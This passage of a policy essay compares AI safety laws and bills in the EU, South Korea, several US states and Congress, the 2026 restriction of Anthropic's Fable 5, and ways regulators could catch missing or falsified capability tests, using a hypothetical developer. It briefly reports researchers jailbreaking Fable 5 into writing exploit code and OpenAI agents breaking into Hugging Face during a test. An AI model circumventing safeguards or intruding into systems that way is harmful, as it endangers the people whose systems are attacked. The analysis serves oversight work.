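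Marlow would therefore have to tell the ministry about its risks and what it had done about them, but no test score would delay the release. If the minister found a violation, he could order Marlow to stop or correct it. The fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If a company of Marlow's size obeyed such an order, it would do so to stay on good terms with the government.

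### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models against those thresholds and act on the results. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments.

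It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test or set a result that bars a release. If the developer's framework requires a delay for a score above ten, the delay is a legal duty. If it doesn't, Marlow can go on sale on 1 March with a summary that mentions its score of fourteen. The developer could also raise the limit from ten to fifteen in February. It would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval.

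*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement the law, explains why the legislature stopped there. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, and AI changes so fast that an early rule may prove bad and hard to remove. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. The evidence should help legislators write better rules. By that standard, it is unfair to call the law a failure for not stopping dangerous models. But the public has to wait for the later rules, and the report says that SB 53 shouldn't be the last word.

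New York nearly banned large developers from releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was in the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the final text drops the ban and largely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

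Illinois added a yearly independent audit with Senate Bill 315, enacted in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. Frontier developers must pay for the audit, and the law has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. Developers must also publish a framework, update it every year, and issue a report before they release a new or modified model.

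An auditor could discover that Marlow had scored fourteen and ignored its own limit of ten, which Marlow's published summary might not reveal. But the audit is annual, so it might happen many months after the release. The duties that the Transparency Coalition lists do not include holding a model back.

### The bill that would have barred a release

California's legislature had passed a stronger measure in August 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have forbidden release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

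The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If the violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. For a model trained with $300 million of computing, the maximum would have been $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a repeated one.

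Even this bill had no fixed trigger. The attorney general could have cited the fourteen networks as evidence of unreasonable risk, and Marlow could have answered that free software breaks into nearly as many. A judge would have had to decide, perhaps after the model had gone on sale. Still, the bill set the standard, so Marlow couldn't have avoided it by writing a looser framework.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, and the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The first objection can't have remained decisive, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California did drop the ban on release, as did New York.

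The table sets these laws beside the vetoed bill.

| Law | Test | Report | Trigger | Consequence | Who checks or enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation and adversarial testing | Serious incidents, and documents on request | None in the Act; Code signatories set their own | Duty to reduce the risk; possible restriction, recall or fine | European Commission |
| South Korea's Framework Act | Risk assessment throughout the system's life | Results go to the science ministry | None | Duty to reduce the risk; possible order to stop or correct a violation | Science minister |
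| California's SB 53 | Chosen by the company | Public summary at release; incidents | The company's own thresholds | Whatever its framework promises | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Chosen by the company | Published framework; incidents within 72 hours | The company's own thresholds | Whatever its framework promises | Attorney general and a new state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Chosen by the company | Public report before release; audit results | The company's own thresholds | Whatever its framework promises | Independent auditor, once a year |
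| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Assessment of whether the model could cause critical harm | Safety plan and yearly audit | "Unreasonable risk" | No release | Attorney general, through the courts |

### Whether these laws reward vague frameworks

The three state laws depend on what the company has promised, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose Marlow is choosing between two sentences for its framework. In the first, it promises not to release a model that breaks into more than ten of the forty networks until its safeguards limit testers to two. In the second, it promises to take appropriate measures if testing indicates a material increase in risk. Releasing the model on 1 March after a score of fourteen would plainly break the first promise. Under the second, Marlow could add a warning to its website and claim that this was an appropriate measure.

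The companies' real documents contain both kinds of sentence. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model was exact enough for outsiders to check it against what the company did with Astra. But it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that the company had broken its promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and treats its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. A company that does this can prevent the attorney general from enforcing its more ambitious promises.

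Defenders of the state laws can reply that companies must at least publish their frameworks, even vague ones. Before that requirement, outsiders couldn't tell a careful plan from an empty one. Now critics, customers and legislators can compare Marlow's framework with a rival's and ask why only the rival gives a number.

Good evidence supports the first half of this reply. GovAI, Reed and colleagues, and the blogger who examined OpenAI's framework all based their criticisms on documents the companies had published.

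The second half is weaker, because exposure only works if it hurts the company. OpenAI's framework was public, yet the company gave no pass mark for its safeguards when it released Astra. Marlow's customers may be content with a vague framework if it gets them the model on 1 March. Publication probably has more effect through legislators, who can tighten a law when they see how companies use the freedom it gives them, but that takes years.

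Higher fines would give firms more reason to write vague promises. The California law's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small next to the $500 million that a delay would cost Marlow, so the law gives Marlow only a slight reason to avoid precise promises. If the legislature raised the maximum to $1 billion, Marlow would be far more likely to keep a precise promise but far less likely to make one. A legislature that wants larger penalties therefore also has to control what frameworks contain.

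The law could require every framework to name at least one measurable result for each major danger, the action that follows from it, and the evidence that would end that action, without choosing the tests itself. The European Code already calls for measurable levels of capability, but only from companies that sign it. *Trust but Verify* treats how detailed a framework should be as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

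A test written into law can become outdated, as OFHEO's did when the mortgage market changed. A law that requires a company to set a numerical limit, but lets the company choose and revise it, avoids most of this problem. Marlow could still set its limit too high or change it later. But it would have to commit to a figure before the January test, and it would find it very difficult to explain raising that figure in February, after scoring fourteen.

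## United States federal review in 2026 and the bills to make it binding

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make AI developers report to the federal government. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to describe the training, explain how it protected the weights and hand over its red-teaming results. Marlow would have had to report that its model broke into fourteen networks, but it could still have released the model on 1 March.

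President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration then resisted most proposals that might slow AI companies, according to Mondaq (2026). Its attitude changed after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. Trump planned to sign a new testing order in May but called off the signing. He feared the order would weaken the American lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. He signed a milder version on 2 June.

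### The order of 2 June 2026

The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to prepare a procedure and a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of military networks, uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

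The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help the government choose those partners. The 30 days may therefore fall well before the public release. If Marlow planned to give its model to security firms on 1 February and to everyone else on 1 March, the government would have the model in January.

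The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying a release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* also reports his view that the order applies only to models that are a large step forward in hacking ability, as Mythos was.

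The order contains only two of the five parts of Marlow's rule, the test and a kind of threshold. Nobody has to submit a model, and the order attaches no penalty or delay to a bad result. The threshold determines only which models the government would like to examine. It is secret, so Marlow couldn't plan around it, although officials may share their assessments with developers. Secrecy makes the test harder to game, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether officials moved the threshold after seeing who had crossed it.

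According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had compared their plan to an "FDA for AI" before the May draft. The signed order rules out that approach in its section on frontier models, which authorises no compulsory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws.

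Lawyers and politicians noticed early that the programme might not stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" and warned of mandatory implications. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that he would watch for attempts to use the testing to pressure companies for political reasons. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, was glad the order avoided licensing but shared Warner's worry.

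The departments finished the framework around the start of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* quotes a White House official who confirmed this on 3 August but did not describe its contents. By then the government had taken two models off the market.

### The Fable 5 restriction

The events in this table come from Anthropic's dated statements and from official letters and announcements.

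| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gives Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work |
| 12 June | A letter from the Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national can have either model. Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 |
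| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide with a new filter |

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut out Americans too. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days.

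Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) is based on a copy of the letter. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. He relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and threatened criminal and civil penalties. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power.

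Anthropic says the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. The jailbreak would have added almost no risk under the baseline test that Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

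Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but the finding had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restriction. The government may have had other evidence, but it hasn't published any. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the decision to fears that an organisation in China had gained access to Mythos, and said it was unclear which organisation or how.

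Accounts of the hours before the letter come mostly from unnamed people and from the two sides themselves. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June and that at least five other companies also called. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic.

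According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote publicly that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* called the controls "a last resort". Anthropic doesn't describe a refusal in its statements, but it argues that the flaw was too narrow to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The two sides may therefore disagree more about how serious the jailbreak was than about what happened.

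Reports also differ on whether the government had cleared the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. A source close to the company told Axios only that officials knew the planned release date and did not object. A formal approval system would have produced a document showing whether the release was approved.

Fable 5 came back with a filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter passes blocked requests to an older model and stops more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had just led to a ban, and it is unclear what test result would have prevented it.

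Lutnick explained the withdrawal by citing the risks "now presented" by the two models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In his letter of 26 June, he said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases but, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted, he did not elaborate. Anthropic itself was more specific, promising the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, computing power for the tests and quick warning of serious jailbreaks.

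The episode is the best evidence so far that a government can impose a costly consequence on a frontier developer. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The European Commission, by comparison, spent its first ten weeks with enforcement powers sending requests for information. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. If Marlow checked its customers' passports, it could obey the same letter and keep selling a model that breaks into fourteen networks to anyone in the United States, including an American who wants to attack a hospital.

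### Whether the voluntary test had become an approval regime

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Critics saw this as part of a pattern.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks the improvised version is worse in some ways. The FDA must decide on technical grounds, through a procedure Congress established, and companies know roughly what it expects. Anthropic instead negotiated in private over an unpublished standard, with no clear route of appeal. The public learned of the jailbreak from the press.

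Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, made a similar charge in an essay. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he wrote that the June order had established "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company must do to get a model cleared. Developers earn back the cost of training in the first months of sales, so he expected this approach to break the industry within three to six months. Commerce lifted its controls within days, so his forecast was never tested. Ball was about to join OpenAI, though he said the views were his own. He favors having certified private auditors check companies against their own safety frameworks, a version of the company-level regulation he has long preferred.

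The government's fullest public answer came from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Other departments had not reviewed the letter because, in his view, a notice to a single company didn't need their review.

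An administration official also told Axios that the government did not see other models as threats because they fell short of Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Marlow could learn from this rough threshold that officials cared about hacking ability, but not how to measure it or what would count as equal to Mythos.

When Kessler was asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. This supports the critics' main claim, because a test isn't really voluntary if a company that skips it risks losing its market.

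Kessler's warning and Cato's description both present the restriction as a danger for companies that avoid the tests, which doesn't quite fit what happened to Anthropic. The company says the American government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, and Reuters' source says the same, but this cooperation evidently didn't protect it. Marlow has less incentive to share its model early if officials can still ban it three days after the launch.

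The lack of a published standard also leaves the government's motive open to doubt. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Ball as unable to tell whether the June ban was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought the company had invited the ban by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. If the government had announced a limit in May and Fable 5 had exceeded it in June, Anthropic would have had much less reason to suspect a grudge, and the government could have defended the ban much more easily.

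Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for that missing standard on 18 June. In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would bring the model back. Two of the signers, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced their own bills that summer.

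Saying that the government approves every frontier model would still be an exaggeration. OpenAI started selling GPT-6 Astra in September, although the company itself rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. The review may have worked smoothly or had little effect, and because the benchmark is classified, nobody outside the government and the company can easily tell which.

### What a bad result would trigger under three bills

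Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete the review and could extend it by another 30.

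The developer could then generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without them. Suppose Marlow submits its model on 20 January. The NSA has until 19 February, or until 21 March with the extension. If it recommends in early March that Marlow repair its filter, Marlow has to make the repair before release, much as it did under the original rule. If the NSA has issued nothing by 21 March, the model can go on sale even if it broke into all forty networks.

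Like OpenAI's June plan, this arrangement protects companies from a slow agency by shifting the risk of delay to the public. It also gives an overworked agency a reason to send a broad, hurried recommendation on the fifty-ninth day, because otherwise it would lose its authority over the model. How often that would happen depends mainly on how many qualified testers the NSA has.

Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an independent auditor would have to find a developer's safety protocols rigorous enough to achieve what the bill calls acceptable levels of catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

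Under this bill, an auditor judges the company's protocols, so Marlow's fourteen practice networks would matter mainly as evidence that those protocols were too weak. Separately, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could therefore cover a model that Marlow had never sold, which the European rules may not. But the fourteen networks would be weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a cautious secretary might well wait for more.

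Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown.

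A bad test result would not trigger the bill's requirements, because an incident counts only if it happens outside red-teaming and other structured testing. The bill might not even cover the breach that prompted it, which began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. It also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it covers an operator that sells access only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If that means revenue from the particular model, the bill would not cover Marlow's model during its first months on sale, when nobody yet knows how people will misuse it.

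The penalties are more convincing. Marlow's delay cost about $6.5 million a day. The bill's ordinary fine of up to $2 million a day is less than that, but the fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, about three times as much. This fine works better than California's maximum of $1 million per violation because it grows for as long as the company disobeys, and because a company can't easily hide that a product is still running.

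| Bill | What leads to a consequence | Consequence | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA makes recommendations after testing the model | Generally no release until the developer carries them out | The developer may release the model after the deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Order to suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Audits and reports continue, and the model stays in use |
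| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident happens outside testing | Order to slow or shut down the system, with fines of up to $20 million a day | The system keeps running |

Only the American AI Security Act resembles Marlow's rule, because it places a government barrier between a test and a release. But that barrier depends on the NSA's recommendation rather than a score fixed beforehand. The agency could then interpret an ambiguous result, such as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Marlow would not learn until February what it had to achieve by March.

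### Federal rules and state laws

A federal law could also preempt, or override, stricter state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state rules for three years. A commission of House Democrats on AI opposed that draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

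The executive branch has been working towards the same end. Pillsbury (2026) reports that, after an earlier Trump order on a national AI policy, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law.

On 19 November Trahan circulated an outline for changing the bill to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal standard, making federal law a minimum. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a maximum. The original version would probably prevent New York from bringing back its abandoned ban on releasing dangerous models, provided lawmakers counted the ban among the barred obligations. Trahan's version would let New York restore it, and Marlow might then face a stricter rule there than under federal law.

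Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule, because fifty different tests would cost more than one and might give contradictory results. But preemption benefits the public only if the federal rule does at least as much as the state laws it replaces. A federal law that required audits but gave the government no usable way to act on the results could leave the public less protected than before.

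### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the November elections Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. None of the three bills had become law by the start of December. The American AI Security Act was before two House committees and the AI Kill Switch Act before one. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

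Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses and must be reintroduced. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then and is drafting a broader one on testing, audits and disclosure. House Democrats have just elected him to their fourth-highest post. Warner, who may lead the Senate's intelligence committee, has proposed a federal process to test and verify models.

Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. All three bills have sponsors from both parties, which makes an override somewhat more plausible, but the sponsors supply far fewer than the 31 Republican votes needed in the House. Trump's June order also states that his administration refuses to impose regulation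 that might stifle innovation.

Voters gave the new majority some reason to act. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question didn't mention mandatory testing, and it combined two different subjects. Voters in the same elections passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, so many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than dangerous models.

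If a large majority of voters supported mandatory tests, that could help a bill survive a veto threat and make a regulator less afraid to hold back a popular product. But their support wouldn't show whether forty practice networks resemble a real hospital's, and it might fade once a delay affected a model they used every day.

### Legal challenges to a release barrier

The Fable 5 restriction relied on export law, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this law applies. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions over the internet and gets answers, but never receives the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to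 a technology is not a release.

The department's best reply is that users can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay counters that engineers can often work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat handing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. On 23 June, a company sued over the restriction. The government withdrew the controls a week later. Courts often decline to rule on an order that no longer exists, so the question may stay open until the next ban.

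A new law could remove this problem by explicitly giving an agency the power. The law would probably have to be explicit because, under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that approval regulation for AI therefore needs new legislation. A president who tried to base it on older laws would risk losing in court. All three bills would grant the power explicitly, though a judge could still question whether a phrase such as "imminent catastrophic risk" covers a particular order.

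Developers would also appeal to the First Amendment's protection of speech. In the 1990s the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that his source code was speech. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case, so the district court's decision doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms behind a model, and probably the text people write with its help, but not the model's weights.

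Mark and Scher think an approval system could survive even if a court disagreed about the weights. Courts are most hostile to government orders that forbid particular speech, and are more willing to accept a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant, such as a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. The deadline in the American AI Security Act would be one of the bill's strengths in court, because the NSA couldn't block a release simply by never deciding. The same deadline looks like a loophole to someone worried about dangerous models, since it can allow a model to be released before anyone has finished testing it.

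Due process also requires the government to follow a fair procedure when it takes away something to which a person or company has a legal right. Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle, but they advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and from what moment. A company that has never had permission to sell a model has a weaker claim than one whose product already has hundreds of millions of users. Holding Marlow's model back in February is therefore less likely to cause a fight over due process than recalling it in April.

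Anthropic's experience shows that a developer would complain about how little evidence it was given. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials described the jailbreak only verbally. In an emergency, courts allow the government to act first and hold a hearing afterwards, but a company can't prepare for that hearing without knowing the evidence. A classified benchmark would make preparing even harder, unless the law let lawyers with security clearances examine the results.

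Mark and Scher think the largest obstacle to approval regulation is that agencies write rules slowly while AI changes quickly. The American AI Security Act would have the Commerce Department write the regulations for covered models, so the first compulsory review could come long after a president signed the bill.

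## How regulators could detect missing tests and false reports

The state laws and federal bills all depend on officials finding out what a company did with its model. Suppose Marlow is determined to release its model on 1 March whatever the network test shows. It can do so in three ways, and another developer could escape the rule altogether:

- Marlow never runs the test.
- Marlow runs the test, finds that the model breaks into fourteen networks, and reports nine.
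- Marlow reports honestly on one version of the model and then sells a more capable one.
- A laboratory that the regulator has never heard of trains a similar model and reports nothing.

Missing tests and false reports call for different kinds of detection. How reliable detection must be depends on the size of the fine. In the earlier example, with a $600 million fine and a delay costing $500 million, Marlow would report a bad result only if the chance of discovery exceeded 83%.

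### A test that nobody ran

A regulator can find a missing test by comparing the models on sale with the reports it has received, which takes no technical skill. The FDA can count missing progress reports this way because it has a list of the drugs with open studies. An AI regulator would need a similar register listing each model version and the date its test report is due.

The comparison works less well for models that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53 covers assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but reports on them are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Officials could notice a missing report, but journalists and researchers couldn't.

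Regulators also can't tell from a register whether a test was serious or token. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy the law. If Marlow's testers had made one quick attempt at each network and found six successes, the register would still show a test completed on time.

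### A bad result that the company withholds

Catching a false report requires repeating the test, reading the company's records or hearing from someone who knows the report is false. *Certified Safe* suggests repeating a random sample of the experiments. Suppose Marlow recorded five of its fourteen successes as failures and so reported nine. The regulator picks some of the forty networks at random and has the model attack them again with the same tools and the same number of attempts. It detects the false report if the model breaks into at least one of the five.

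| Networks repeated | Chance of discovery if the model always succeeds again | Chance if it succeeds again half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 42% |
| 12 | 85% | 56% |
| 24 | 99% | 84% |

To pass 83%, the regulator has to repeat twelve networks if the model is consistent and twenty-four if it isn't. Either number is well short of the whole test. However, the regulator needs testers as skilled as Marlow's, because a weak attempt would fail on the same networks that Marlow claims its model couldn't enter.

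A mismatch doesn't prove that Marlow lied, because the same model may fail a task one day and succeed the next, so even an honest report will sometimes disagree with the repeat. Investigators would therefore need the original records of each attempt. Those records would also reveal selective reporting that a repeat can't, such as Marlow running the whole test five times and reporting only the lowest score. A law could require the testing software to log every run automatically and forbid the company from deleting the logs.

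### California's rules for auditors

If a regulator has too few testers, private auditors can do some of this work. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the duty to meet opponents' objections, according to a California Assembly analysis. On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate auditors but still don't oblige any AI company to hire one. (Virginia's governor had approved a bill on independent verification organisations in April, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) shows.)

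The first Californian law, AB 1405, creates a register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, Mondaq reports. The law also sets rules on independence:

- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest could be expected to affect its judgement.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous twelve months.
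- Its staff may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it, according to the California Legislature's summary.

The audit report must describe its limitations and say whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Auditors must keep the reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

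An audit is covered if it checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Marlow kept its published limit of ten would count, since SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework. A test of what the model can do might not count if it has no connection to a legal duty, so some of the people who measure dangerous capabilities may never have to register.

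The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. The state will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations if they show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. They must disclose their methods when they apply and report to the state every year. The state must set out how it would suspend or remove an organisation for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor security.

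A company might hire one of these organisations for protection in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the company's having been audited to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, under the law as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). According to Mondaq, the phrase is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

That is a weak incentive for the companies that most need checking. If Marlow expects a good report, an audit protects it at little cost. If it knows that it ignored its own limit, it would do better not to commission an audit, because a hospital's lawyers might later obtain the report. The companies Polinsky and Shavell describe avoid testing for much the same reason when they would have to disclose a bad result.

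### Who pays the auditor

SB 813 lets an auditor accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the findings. This bars a company from paying more for favorable findings. But an auditor that earns $3 million a year from Marlow and hopes to keep the contract for another four years could still lose $12 million by displeasing the company.

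Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous, a METR employee, described a similar "soft pressure" to a state Senate hearing in October, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These comments show that people in the field feel pressure under the present arrangement, though neither shows that an evaluator has softened a finding.

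Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted. Marlow could likewise ask three auditors how they would score an ambiguous success and then hire the most generous one.

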